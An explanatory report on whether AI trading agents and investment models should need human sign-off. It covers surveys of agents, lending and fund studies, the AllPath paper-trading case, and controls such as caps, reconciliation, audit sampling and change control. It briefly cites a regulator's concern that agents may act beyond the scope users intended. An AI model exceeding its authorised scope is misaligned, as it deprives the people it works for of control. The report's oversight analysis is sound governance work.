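In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) counted how many AI agents for trading options require a person's approval. Options are contracts that give the buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The study covers large language model agents that individual investors can connect to their brokerage accounts, so it provides little evidence about asset managers.

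The researchers screened 765 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with brokers' documentation and academic papers. They found 215 eligible GitHub projects, too many to examine in depth. They scored 26 systems: all eight broker interfaces they found for AI agents, both eligible academic systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity), and nine less popular projects chosen to cover a wider range of designs.

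Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, and 17 can do so without a mandatory human step. Ten of those 17 have no approval step at all. The other seven have one, but the agent can complete it itself, it is off by default, or a user can switch it off. Three systems always require a person to approve every order. In the remaining two of the 22, the language model can only veto orders.

Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model. The way the researchers chose the systems matters for this figure:

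| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade without a mandatory human step | Enforce a limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Open source, chosen for variety | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten systems with a limit come from the group that the researchers chose for variety, so that group can't be used to estimate how common a design is. Of the 15 systems that are brokers' interfaces or more popular projects, only four enforce a limit outside the model, and 13 can trade without a mandatory human step. These 15 are a better guide to what investors are likely to find, although the sample is small.

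The counts describe documented features at one point in time, so they may miss limits that a broker doesn't publish and include limits that a user has switched off. They cover systems, not users or money, so they don't show how much retail investors let these agents trade or how many customers choose to approve every order.

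## Whether human review improves investment decisions

Human approval can make an investment decision better or worse. The €200 million fund's manager saves her clients money if she spots the double-counted sales and refuses the pump-maker purchase, but she costs them a profit if she refuses a sound purchase because she has never liked industrial companies. Most reviewers probably do both, so review could lower a fund's average return while still protecting it from its worst losses.

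Suppose the software proposes 100 orders of €1 million each, of which 95 are sound and would earn 5%, and five are faulty and would lose 30%. A reviewer rejects three of the faulty orders but also 20 of the sound ones, and the money for the rejected orders earns nothing.

| Illustration | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound orders placed | 95 | 75 |
| Faulty orders placed | 5 | 2 |
| Gain on sound orders | €4.75 million | €3.75 million |
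| Loss on faulty orders | €1.5 million | €0.6 million |
| Profit | €3.25 million | €3.15 million |

The reviewer cuts the fund's losses on faulty orders by €900,000 but lowers its overall profit by €100,000. Catching one faulty order makes up for refusing six sound ones, so she would have broken even if she had refused 18 sound orders. A client who cares only about the average return would not use a reviewer, but a pension scheme that can't afford a very bad year might think €100,000 a fair price for insurance.

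### Accepting too readily and rejecting too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip their own checks most often when they have a lot of other work. Language models may make this worse because their fluent explanations make their answers more believable.

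Better software can make people less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found, in an experiment with recruiters, that people were more likely to put in less effort when the AI's advice was very good. A fund could have the same problem. If its model proposes one bad purchase in 500, a reviewer may approve orders for months without finding anything wrong, and she may have stopped checking them by then.

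Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount a machine's answer even when it is more accurate than one's own. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) lists several proposed causes: people forgive a machine's mistakes less easily than a person's, they distrust machines when the stakes are high, and some experts see them as a threat to their authority. A portfolio manager whose job is to review software's decisions also has a reason to overrule them sometimes, because a reviewer who never changes anything looks easy to replace.

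How much people defer to software varies widely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed the recommendations of a risk-scoring tool 70% of the time. The review also describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people were more accurate with an algorithm's advice than without it, but much less accurate than the algorithm alone.

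A fund can't detect either bias from its approval rate. Suppose exactly two of 100 orders are faulty and a reviewer approves 98. Her approval rate is the same whether she refused both faulty orders or approved them and refused two sound ones.

### What researchers found before today's models

Much of the best evidence comes from lending, because a lender soon learns whether a borrower paid. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 companies that sell goods on credit. All used a scoring firm's model, which recommended how much credit to give each customer. The researchers gave half the companies a slider for adjusting the recommendation and told them to use their expertise and private information.

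The companies with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other companies. Nearly all of this improvement came from private borrowers with no social media accounts, and the model probably had little data on them. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. It made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Those suppliers also won more orders, so they may have taken the extra risk on purpose.

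The experiment followed payments for only two months, and Costello sat on the scoring firm's advisory board. Some companies in the control group could already depart from the model, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It is still good evidence that people can improve on a model when they have information the model lacks.

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known comparison for investment funds. It covers more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014 and separates systematic funds, which trade by rules with little or no daily human involvement, from discretionary funds, where people make the decisions. The returns below are annual averages after fees and exclude what an investor could have earned from well-known market factors. The last column divides the return by its volatility.

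| Type of fund | Return | Volatility | Return ÷ volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Macro funds bet on broad movements in things like currencies and interest rates. Systematic macro funds earned three times as much as discretionary ones, but with twice the volatility. Harvey and colleagues conclude that the two approaches perform similarly after adjusting for risk, and that investors' distrust of systematic funds is unjustified. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds.

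These figures are weak evidence about the value of human sign-off, because managers of discretionary funds choose investments themselves and don't necessarily review a machine's choices. The researchers also sorted funds by looking for words such as "algorithm" and "model" in their descriptions, so a fund could count as systematic even if its manager approved every trade its model proposed. Still, the figures don't support the assumption that a fund does better whenever people make the decisions.

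In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2022), Cao, Jiang and colleagues trained an "AI analyst" to predict share prices 12 months ahead and tested it against human analysts' forecasts from 2001 to 2018. In the published version, the AI beat the human forecast 54.5% of the time, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). People did better on companies in financial distress and on those whose value lay in things like research and staff, while the AI did better when there was a lot of public information to process.

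The researchers then gave the analysts' forecasts to the AI as extra data. In the 2022 draft, this combined model beat the AI alone in 55.8% of cases. In the published version, it avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The draft gave lower figures, 76% and 32%, and defined an extreme error as one larger than 90% of analysts' recent errors on the same company. Adding the forecasts reduced very large mistakes much more than it improved average accuracy, which would suit a client who fears a bad year.

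However, the analysts in this study did not review the AI's forecasts. They made their own without seeing the AI's, and the software set the weight given to the analysts' forecasts. This avoids automation bias, because people can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. A fund could do the same by asking the manager what she thinks the pump maker is worth before showing her the software's target.

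### Loan officers with the final say

More recent studies look at people who see the machine's recommendation and can overrule it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan, how much to lend and at what interest rate. A loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The researchers analysed about 18,500 loans approved in 2024 and estimated what each would have earned on the AI's terms.

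The officers did better than the AI on 52% of the loans, but their average result was worse by about 0.5% of the amount lent. A few very bad decisions account for the difference. Even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme results, the officers' worst decision cost 27% of the loan, and their best gained 11%. Human review here seems to have made large losses worse.

Cao and colleagues found nearly the opposite, possibly because the officers could enlarge a loan as well as refuse it. Their loans were 27% larger on average than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates, and the AI had advised against 61% of them altogether. Lending more than the AI suggests increases the loss if the borrower defaults. In a fund, this would be like letting the reviewer raise the €2 million pump-maker order to €2.5 million, or buy shares the software had rejected, but sign-off doesn't have to include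 either power.

The study also leaves out the loans that officers refused. If an officer turned down a fraudster whom the AI had approved, no loan was made, so her good decision isn't in the data. The results therefore show how well officers approve loans, but give little evidence of how many serious losses they prevent. The AI's profits are also estimates, because nobody can observe how a borrower would have behaved on different terms.

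Its findings about working conditions are probably more useful to a fund. Officers added more value when their written comments contained information the AI lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help repay. They did worse when they knew the borrower, when they were behind colleagues on their approval targets, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse with unfamiliar industries and, to a smaller extent, when they were tired. Limits on attention and knowledge explained more of the variation than conflicts of interest or private information.

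Yang and colleagues tested 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank in September 2021. Each banker judged ten personal loans, saw an AI model's risk rating for each one, and then gave a final recommendation on whether to invest. The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time, and departing from its advice in the other cases brought no measurable benefit. Their recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but this difference could be due to chance. With so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from about eight points worse to two points better.

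*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a field experiment on loan evaluations. The algorithm was already very accurate, so agreeing with it was usually right. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from the fairly few cases where evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other and overruled it. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

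The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Those who could see them did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule. They mainly approved good borrowers whom the algorithm had wrongly rejected, without approving many more bad ones. Lu doesn't say how large the improvement was. For a fund, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the software's reason for buying the pump maker, "sales up 40%", next to the company's cash receipts, which have not risen.

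Human reviewers can sometimes improve on an AI's assessment without having private information. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical credit profiles, some of whom went through human checks after an AI had set their interest rate. The reviewers raised rates, and the size of the increase helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted. They seem to have interpreted the same information differently from the AI. They may also have been cautious to protect themselves, in which case some sound borrowers paid more than they should have.

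Giving people the hardest cases can lead to worse decisions. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* finds that loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans approved by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, people's results got much worse while the algorithm's held fairly steady.

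This is compatible with the slider experiment, where people helped most with obscure borrowers. An obscure case is different from a complicated one. The suppliers in that experiment had often spoken to their customers, and some had recorded useful notes about them. A person with a complicated file and no extra information has to do more of the work that software is good at.

### How little anyone has tested with current models

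Almost no published study examines human review of a current AI model's investments. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) comes fairly close. It tested whether adding human analysts' recommendations to a language-model agent's share selections improved the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is the return above cash divided by volatility.

The best portfolio selected by the agent alone had a ratio of 0.61. With the analysts' recommendations added, the best had a ratio of 0.37, above the market's 0.27. Under one method of deciding how much of each share to hold, however, adding the recommendations always raised the ratio, in one case from 0.11 to 0.26. A conventional quantitative model without the agent or analysts reached 1.01. None of these results shows how well a person would review the agent's selections, because the analysts had not seen them and the best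 of many portfolios may owe its ratio partly to luck.

Researchers also lack a reliable baseline for what AI models earn without human review, so it is hard to say what a reviewer adds. In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed public research up to the end of August 2026. They found real progress in prediction and text analysis but few audited records of AI investing real money. They also found no general AI method that had been shown to beat the market durably after costs and risk, though a firm with such a method would have little reason to publish it.

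### AllPath: one agent under two sets of rules

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a current model working with and without approval. It describes a trading agent, also called AllPath, built on Anthropic's Claude models. The agent ran on a paper account, which trades at real market prices with pretend money. Ordinary code monitored its investments and applied its trading rules, such as selling a share if the price fell below $170. Every night the agent reviewed the day and could propose changes to those rules. Zhang, who was also the operator, approved or refused them.

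From 11 to 27 August 2026, every change the agent proposed in its nightly review needed his approval. From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, those changes took effect without approval if they passed automatic checks on things like version numbers. Changes from his chats with the agent needed approval throughout.

| Rule changes | Proposed | Took effect | Refused | Replaced by a newer proposal |
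|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, approval needed | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly review, automatic | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, approval needed | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 |

All three refusals came from Zhang, and the automatic checks rejected nothing. In the two nightly proposals he refused, the agent wanted to buy chip-makers' shares at higher prices after a rally had pushed them above what it had planned to pay. He thought the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for prices to fall. The proposals were consistent and broke no limit, so automatic checks could not have rejected them. Zhang doesn't report what the refused purchases would have earned, so it is unclear whether he was right.

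One of the four approved changes corrected a limit on how much of the portfolio could be invested in Nvidia shares. The limit was supposed to be 12%, but someone had entered it as 12 in a system that recorded holdings as decimals, where 12 means 1,200%. The limit could therefore never have stopped a purchase. The agent found the error, which people had missed, in its nightly review, and Zhang approved the correction.

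Approval took a median of 8.8 hours, and one decision took more than three days because of a weekend. Automatic changes took effect within about two minutes. Waiting until morning probably does little harm when an investor expects to keep a rule for months.

Zhang kept reviewing the agent's rules after the approval step was removed. The agent added 19 rules by itself in the automatic period, and he later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Some of the 11 may not have been mistakes, since he could have removed them for other reasons. But if the account had held real money, it would have traded for about a week under rules its owner didn't want.

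The second period also had a drawdown breaker. If the account fell more than a set fraction below its highest value, the agent's changes would need approval again until a person reset the breaker. The account never fell that far and the breaker never tripped, so the period provides no evidence that the breaker would have worked or that bringing the operator back after a large loss would have helped.

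Several of the worst failures had nothing to do with approving proposals. For days, all four active strategies were marked as drafts, so the system did not monitor their stop-losses (orders to sell after a fall in price), even though they looked normal on every screen. The system also recorded trades that had never happened. Zhang found both problems by inspecting the system himself. An approval queue would not have shown them because neither produced a request.

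### Why AllPath can't show which rules earn more

Zhang does not report the account's returns and says that returns over seven and a half weeks would prove nothing. The two periods were consecutive, and the market rose in August and behaved differently in September, so better returns in September could have come from either the automatic changes or the market.

Running two copies of the agent side by side would solve that problem but not the shortage of data. Suppose the version without approval really earns two percentage points a year more, and the gap between the two accounts typically swings by ten points a year through chance. By the usual statistical standard, the number of years needed to detect the difference is roughly:

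> (2 × yearly swing ÷ true difference)² = (2 × 10 ÷ 2)² = 100 years

Over five weeks, chance would typically move the gap in returns by about three points, while the real advantage would add 0.2 points. Even a true difference of five points a year would take 16 years to detect. Studying many operators at once would shorten that time, as long as their accounts did not all rise and fall together.

Few of the decisions were about individual trades. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue, and Zhang approved 11. The rest followed automatically from rules. He was also judging his own system with no money at stake, and might have been more careful, or more nervous, with his savings in it. The results do show that a person can object to things automatic checks can't detect. A firm could learn more by recording what every refused order would have earned, which would show within a year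 or two whether its reviewers' refusals were better than random ones.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. The requirement therefore gives the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is supposedly checking it, and can blame that person when it fails.

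The second half of the savings-bank study fits this argument. Yang and colleagues gave the bank's customers investment advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up experiment suggested that they did so because a person's involvement made them more comfortable, and found no sign that they thought the advice was more accurate. The advice was in fact no more accurate when a banker was involved. Customers gained from following it because it was fairly good, but the same comfort could lead them to follow bad advice.

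Green's argument was about governments, and it may apply less to large investment clients. A pension scheme can question its manager, write its own contract and leave, whereas someone who is refused a state benefit can't take her case to a competing government. The difference is smaller for a private saver who sees "our experts review every decision" in a brochure and has no way to find out how long each review takes.

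A better reply is that review sometimes works. The evaluators who looked for contradictions improved on a very accurate algorithm, and the suppliers with a slider reduced late payments. If the results depend on how review is designed, firms should improve the design instead of abandoning review. Green could accept most of this. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public examine both the justification and the evidence.

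If a fund drops sign-off by a weak reviewer and keeps the same model, its clients lose whatever protection the reviewer gave them, which may be small but probably isn't zero. Green's argument is strongest against using a reviewer to justify adopting a model that would otherwise be unacceptable. A fund can guard against this by first asking whether it would let the model trade a small sum with no reviewer. If it wouldn't because the model makes too many mistakes, adding a reviewer is unlikely to be enough.

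### Which decisions to send to a person

The evidence supports human review of decisions where the reviewer is likely to know something the software doesn't. For the €200 million fund, these might be purchases of small companies that few analysts follow, companies whose value depends on their staff or research, and companies close to bankruptcy. Buying the pump maker would not normally need review, because it is a listed company with published accounts, though a manager who has visited its factory might have something to add.

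It also makes sense to ask for her approval when the information behind an order conflicts. The software could compare the pump maker's reported sales with its cash receipts and last published accounts, and send her the order if they disagree. This check would have flagged the double-counted sales and given her a specific question to answer. Complexity alone is a poor reason to involve her. If an order depends on the relationships between 40 bonds, the car-loan results suggest she may well do worse than the software.

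None of these studies shows that people judge large orders better than small ones. The reason to require human approval above a certain order size is therefore that checking a large order costs little compared with a mistake on it.

Changes to the software's own rules and limits should require human approval, however small. They are rare compared with orders, they can usually wait until morning, and one mistake can affect every later trade. A reviewer should test a changed limit as well as read it. Testing a purchase worth 15% of the AllPath account would have shown that the 12% limit didn't work.

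The fund must also decide what the reviewer may do with an order. If its main aim is to avoid large losses, she should be able to refuse or reduce an order but not enlarge it. That rule would forgo some profit, because the Chinese loan officers tended to add more profit when they lent more than the AI recommended, despite occasional large losses. A manager who wants to buy €3 million of the pump maker's shares when the software proposes €2 million may have a good reason. The fund could treat the extra €1 million as her own investment idea and have a second person approve it.

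## Monitoring the cap and dealing with breaches

A year after signing its 10% clause, the pension scheme may ask the manager to show that the software stayed under the cap. To be able to show this, the firm has to record who decided on each purchase at the time it is made. A list of holdings isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether a person approved the purchase of 50,000 shares of the pump maker.

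### What to record

For the €2 million pump-maker order, which the order system held because it exceeded the approval threshold, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2, which the committee approved on 3 March |
| Proposal | Buy 50,000 shares at about €40, because sales are rising |
| Amount proposed | €2 million |
| Approver | The portfolio manager |
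| Time spent | Opened at 10:04, decided at 10:13 |
| Decision | Buy only 40,000 shares |
| Outcome | Bought 40,000 shares for €1.61 million |
| Room left under the share cap | €600,000 before and after |

A purchase that a person approved doesn't reduce the room left under the cap. The firm should record the remaining room with every order, along with the net asset value (NAV) used to calculate it, since a 10% cap moves with the size of the fund. If NAV falls from €200 million to €190 million, the cap falls from €20 million to €19 million. Without these records, an auditor couldn't tell in December whether an order in June was within the limit.

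The firm also needs a complete list of its models, because nobody will count the purchases of a model that isn't on it. In its toolkit, IOSCO asks for such lists, as well as logs of AI-generated outcomes and explanations of the AI's logic, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026). Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, says in IA's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), a podcast for British investment managers, that with good records a firm can still work out what happened after the people who ran a model have left.

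### Comparing the records with the trades

A faulty order system may also keep faulty records, so an independent team should check them against outside records. The team should get a list of trades directly from the broker and a list of holdings directly from the custodian (the bank that keeps the fund's assets). It shouldn't report to anyone who builds or runs the model.

Suppose the order system shows €19.7 million invested without sign-off, but the broker's list includes €400,000 of purchases that match no approval. The team traces the difference to the pump maker. The manager had cut the order to 40,000 shares, but the execution algorithm bought the original 50,000. Nobody approved the extra 10,000 shares, so the true total is €20.1 million and the fund is over its cap. Until the team can explain such a difference, it should count the money as automated.

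The team has to check each trade for an approval, to find purchases that nobody approved, and each approval for a trade, to find orders that changed or never went out. The AllPath system recorded trades that never happened, and a comparison with the broker's list would have revealed them. Some differences are harmless. For example, if a company splits each of its shares into two, the fund holds twice as many shares without having bought any.

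### What supervisors can ask for

The toolkit's questions for supervisors cover governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping. Nathanail says supervisors can take them into a firm and check the answers against other sources. She expects a firm to be able to show that people have been involved and that it can shut the AI down if necessary. An examiner could test a share cap by picking ten holdings from the custodian's list and asking for the record behind each one.

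The toolkit also has indicators, which Nathanail describes as a way to follow AI across markets more than to oversee a particular firm. They draw on work by the Financial Stability Board, whose 2025 report for the G20 proposed indicators that authorities could collect through surveys, company data and existing supervision. These include the share of AI models in firms' model inventories, supervisors' findings about explainability and validation, and the extent of human oversight in automated systems, according to A-Team Insight. The first counts models, so like the surveys of AI use, it doesn't measure money.

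A regulator is unlikely to notice a breach before the firm does. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) reports that authorities mostly collect data through regular reporting, examinations and contact with firms. Only a few survey respondents had any real-time monitoring, and most did not use AI for monitoring.

A fund could turn the indicators into a monthly report to its client. The report should give the highest automated share during the month as well as the share on the last day, because a share that reached 14% on the 12th could be back at 9% by the 31st. It could also list unexplained differences, breaches, refused orders and changes to models.

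Handbooks from Singapore's Project MindForge can help with the procedures behind such a report. MAS runs the project with a consortium that includes BlackRock, Eastspring Investments, GIC and State Street, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge*. In November 2025 the consortium published a handbook for executives, and in March 2026 it published a more detailed one on putting AI risk management into practice. The second covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Both accompany MAS's guidelines on AI risk, so a manager in Singapore could use them to turn a model's risk rating into named duties, tests and records, though she and her client would still have to agree on the cap itself.

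### Breaches that nobody decided on

Suppose a $1 billion fund has a 10% cap on what its software may invest without human approval, and the software has invested $95 million. Those holdings then gain 20% while the other $905 million stays flat. They are now worth $114 million in a fund of $1,019 million, so their share has risen from 9.5% to 11.2% without a new investment decision.

This is a passive breach, one caused by events outside the manager's control. A gain of just under 6% would have been enough to cause it, as would a fall of about 5.5% in the holdings that people approved, or client withdrawals of more than $50 million paid from the approved part of the fund. An active breach is caused by the firm or its software, for example by buying another $10 million of stock without approval when the unapproved portion was already 9.5%. Some contracts avoid passive breaches by testing a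 limit only when the fund buys something.

Under guidelines that China's fund association brought into force in August 2024, a private securities fund may put at most 25% of its net assets into one asset. If market movements push a holding above the limit, the manager has 20 trading days to bring it back. The delay protects investors, because a manager who had to sell immediately might get a poor price. The EU's directive on UCITS funds requires the manager to make the correction a priority while taking investors' interests into account, but sets no fixed deadline.

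A cure period of 20 trading days is reasonable for reducing a holding in one company, but it is a long time to leave software trading above its cap. The software in the earlier example replaces its whole portfolio 50 times a year, or about once every five trading days. It could therefore replace everything four times during the cure period without a person approving any of the new investments, and the share might stay at 11.2% throughout.

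The contract could ban unapproved purchases from the day of the breach and allow 20 days to reduce existing holdings. The software could still sell, but it couldn't use the proceeds to buy something else. If it bought another $1 million of shares during those 20 days, the passive breach would become an active one.

The fund could get back to 10% by selling about $12 million of the automated holdings. Alternatively, a person could review that amount of the holdings and adopt them as her own, an option that a fund with too much money in one company lacks. This would save trading costs and might be sensible if the shares are good. Her approval would come too late to count as sign-off, so the contract would have to permit it. She should date her approval on the day she gives it, so that the records still show the breach.

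An active breach should have no cure period. The firm should stop the software's purchases at once, tell the client, and find out whether the cause was a counting mistake, an order that bypassed the checks, or a person who changed a limit. Selling the excess immediately may still be unwise, but the client would normally want the manager to pay for any loss on it and the fund to keep any gain.

A fund can also leave some room below the cap. If it stops unapproved purchases at about 8.5% of NAV, the automated part can gain 20% relative to the rest of the fund before it reaches 10%. But the software then uses less of its budget in ordinary times.

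### How many decisions to audit

Reconciliation can show that a person approved an order, but not that the order was sensible or the review careful. To check that, somebody has to examine individual decisions, and a firm that makes 20,000 a year can examine only some of them. *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, an article in The Asian Banker, reports that the FSB accepted in its draft guidance of June 2026 that people can't continuously monitor every decision an agent makes. The FSB recommended supplementing human monitoring with AI that monitors other AI. A firm that did this would need to audit the monitoring system too.

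If 1% of decisions are wrong, each random check has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The chance that n checks find at least one error is:

> 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 95% at 299 checks. The number depends heavily on how rare the errors are:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At ten minutes each, 299 checks take about 50 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours for all 20,000 decisions. If the auditor finds no errors in the sample, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the decisions were wrong, but that could still mean almost 200 mistakes.

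The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error she checks. If she recognises only half, she needs 598 checks. She also needs to draw them from the whole year, because a faulty data feed might have affected only two weeks in October. Spread evenly, the original sample comes to about 25 checks a month, which gives only a 22% chance of finding an error in any one month. Because a small monthly sample is unlikely to reveal a problem quickly, the fund still needs automatic comparisons, such as sales against cash receipts.

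A simple random sample gives a €50,000 order the same chance of selection as a €4 million one. Auditors often sample random euros instead of random orders, which makes the larger order 80 times as likely to be selected. This suits a cap on capital, but it would rarely pick the small orders that software places without approval. A firm could take one sample from the orders that people approved, weighted by money, and a separate sample from the unapproved orders.

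### When review has become a formality

Some warning signs appear in the approval records before an auditor opens a single order. Each of them can have another explanation, so the firm should investigate before accusing anyone:

| What the records show | What else could explain it | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves nearly everything within seconds | She read the proposals earlier in another system, or the software is very good | Check when she opened the documents, and send her faulty test orders |
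| A €4 million order takes no longer than a €1 million one | The larger orders are in companies she knows well | Compare only orders in companies new to the fund |
| Approvals arrive together just before the deadline | The orders depend on one another, so she considered them as a group | Ask her to explain one of them |
| She refuses fewer orders on busy days | Busy days bring more routine rebalancing | Compare similar orders on busy and quiet days |

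Test orders give the clearest evidence of whether a reviewer is checking what she approves. The firm might insert ten orders a quarter with an obvious fault, such as sales figures that contradict the published accounts, and count how many she refuses. If she approves eight of them, the quality of the model's orders can't be the reason. The system has to block test orders from reaching the market even if she approves them, and reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests.

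If a reviewer fails the test, the cause may be her job more than her own ability or effort. A reviewer who gets 22 seconds per order, for example, would fail however diligent she was. According to Mondaq, the toolkit suggests considering whether human overseers are able to do the work, know the system's design and limitations, and are sufficiently accountable for their oversight.

The people who monitor the reviewers can become careless in the same way. Another Mondaq article describes a compliance analyst who relies on an AI-generated summary without checking it independently. A firm could end up with one person approving the software's proposed trades without reading them, and a second person reading only an AI-generated report that everything is in order.

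### Two Sigma's unlocked settings

In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades largely by computer model. Two Sigma had a process for approving models before they traded with clients' money. But it kept some of the models' settings in a database that many employees could edit, so they could change a live model without asking anyone.

Employees had recognised weaknesses of this kind by March 2019, according to the SEC's order, and some had warned senior people about them. Two Sigma did not fix them until August 2023, more than four years later. From late 2021 to August 2023, a researcher made unauthorised changes to 14 live models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. A CFA Institute post says he did so for nearly four years, but the period was less than two.

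Some of Two Sigma's funds and client accounts earned about $165 million less than they would have without the changes, while others earned over $400 million more. Anyone who watched only the firm's total profits would have seen a gain and might have had no reason to look for a problem. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation, and two of its companies paid penalties of $45 million each without admitting or denying the findings.

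The SEC later sued the researcher. It alleges that he secretly changed settings meant to keep his models' forecasts different from those of the firm's existing models, and that his pay rose as a result. If the allegation is right, his models' forecasts overlapped with the existing ones more than the people who approved them believed.

The order also found that Two Sigma had broken an SEC rule protecting whistleblowers by requiring departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. At AXA Rosenberg, a senior man concealed an error that an employee had found, but Two Sigma took years to act on a weakness even though its employees had reported it. A firm therefore needs a deadline for fixing known faults and someone with the power to suspend a model when the deadline passes.

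### Controlling changes to the model

A share cap would not have prevented what happened at Two Sigma. If software has invested $80 million of the $1 billion fund, the automated share is still 8% after someone alters the software's settings. Every order could be below the threshold and the reconciliation could match exactly while the fund traded on a strategy that no committee had seen.

With AI agents, "the model" covers more than code and settings. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that, according to the FSB's final guidance, an agent's actions and capabilities can change, especially when it gets new tools or prompts. An agent that could only read company accounts in March might be able to place orders in April because someone connected it to another program. Cahill's *AI Model Validation in Regulated Financial Firms* notes that FINRA's 2026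 oversight report lists agents acting beyond the scope their users intended as a risk. The version number in the firm's records should therefore change whenever the code, settings, prompts, tools, data sources or supplier's model change.

The person who proposes a change shouldn't be able to put it into use. A second person should test and approve it, and only a controlled release system should be able to edit the live version. Each morning, that system can calculate a digital fingerprint of the files to be used for trading and compare it with the approved version's. If they differ, the software doesn't start. For a model that runs on a supplier's computers, the firm may have to rely on a contract that requires notice of updates and on a fixed set of test cases that it runs every day.

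Emergencies need an exception to committee approval, because a risk manager who finds a fault shouldn't have to wait for the next meeting. She could make changes that reduce what the software may do, such as halving its budget or removing a data source. Changes that give it more freedom would always wait for the committee. Trades under an unapproved version should count as an active breach even if the automated share is below the cap, since the committee approved the budget for a different model.

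### Who may raise the cap

If the cap is in the client's contract, the client and the manager must both agree to raise it. The board can change a limit in its own risk appetite statement, and a committee can change a model's budget within that limit. The team that built the model may ask for more money but shouldn't vote on the request. But the head of risk should be able to lower the cap alone, on the same day.

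The CFA Institute post warns of "governance drift", in which a firm gives software more freedom without improving its oversight. Firms may loosen a setting to reduce the number of overrides and never tighten it again, or extend a system to new uses because it "seems to work". A firm may be similarly tempted after a passive breach. When the automated share reaches 11.2%, raising the cap to 12% ends the breach without anyone selling or reviewing any holdings. The firm should correct the breach first and consider a higher cap separately.

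A request to raise the cap should include the daily automated share, every breach and its cause, the results of audits and test orders, and the history of changes to the model. Evidence from the current version counts for more than evidence from earlier ones, and the record should restart after a major change. The committee also needs a test at the larger size, because a strategy that can sell $100 million of shares in a day without moving prices may move them by selling $200 million.

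The committee can use the audit sample to judge roughly how large a cap the AI's record supports. If mistakes lose a fixed proportion of the money involved, the error rate must halve to keep the expected loss the same when the automated share doubles. A firm that set a 10% cap on the basis of 299 error-free checks would need about 598, all on the current version, to support a 20% cap with the same confidence. The committee could then approve the higher cap for six months, after which the cap would return to 10% unless the committee voted to extend it.
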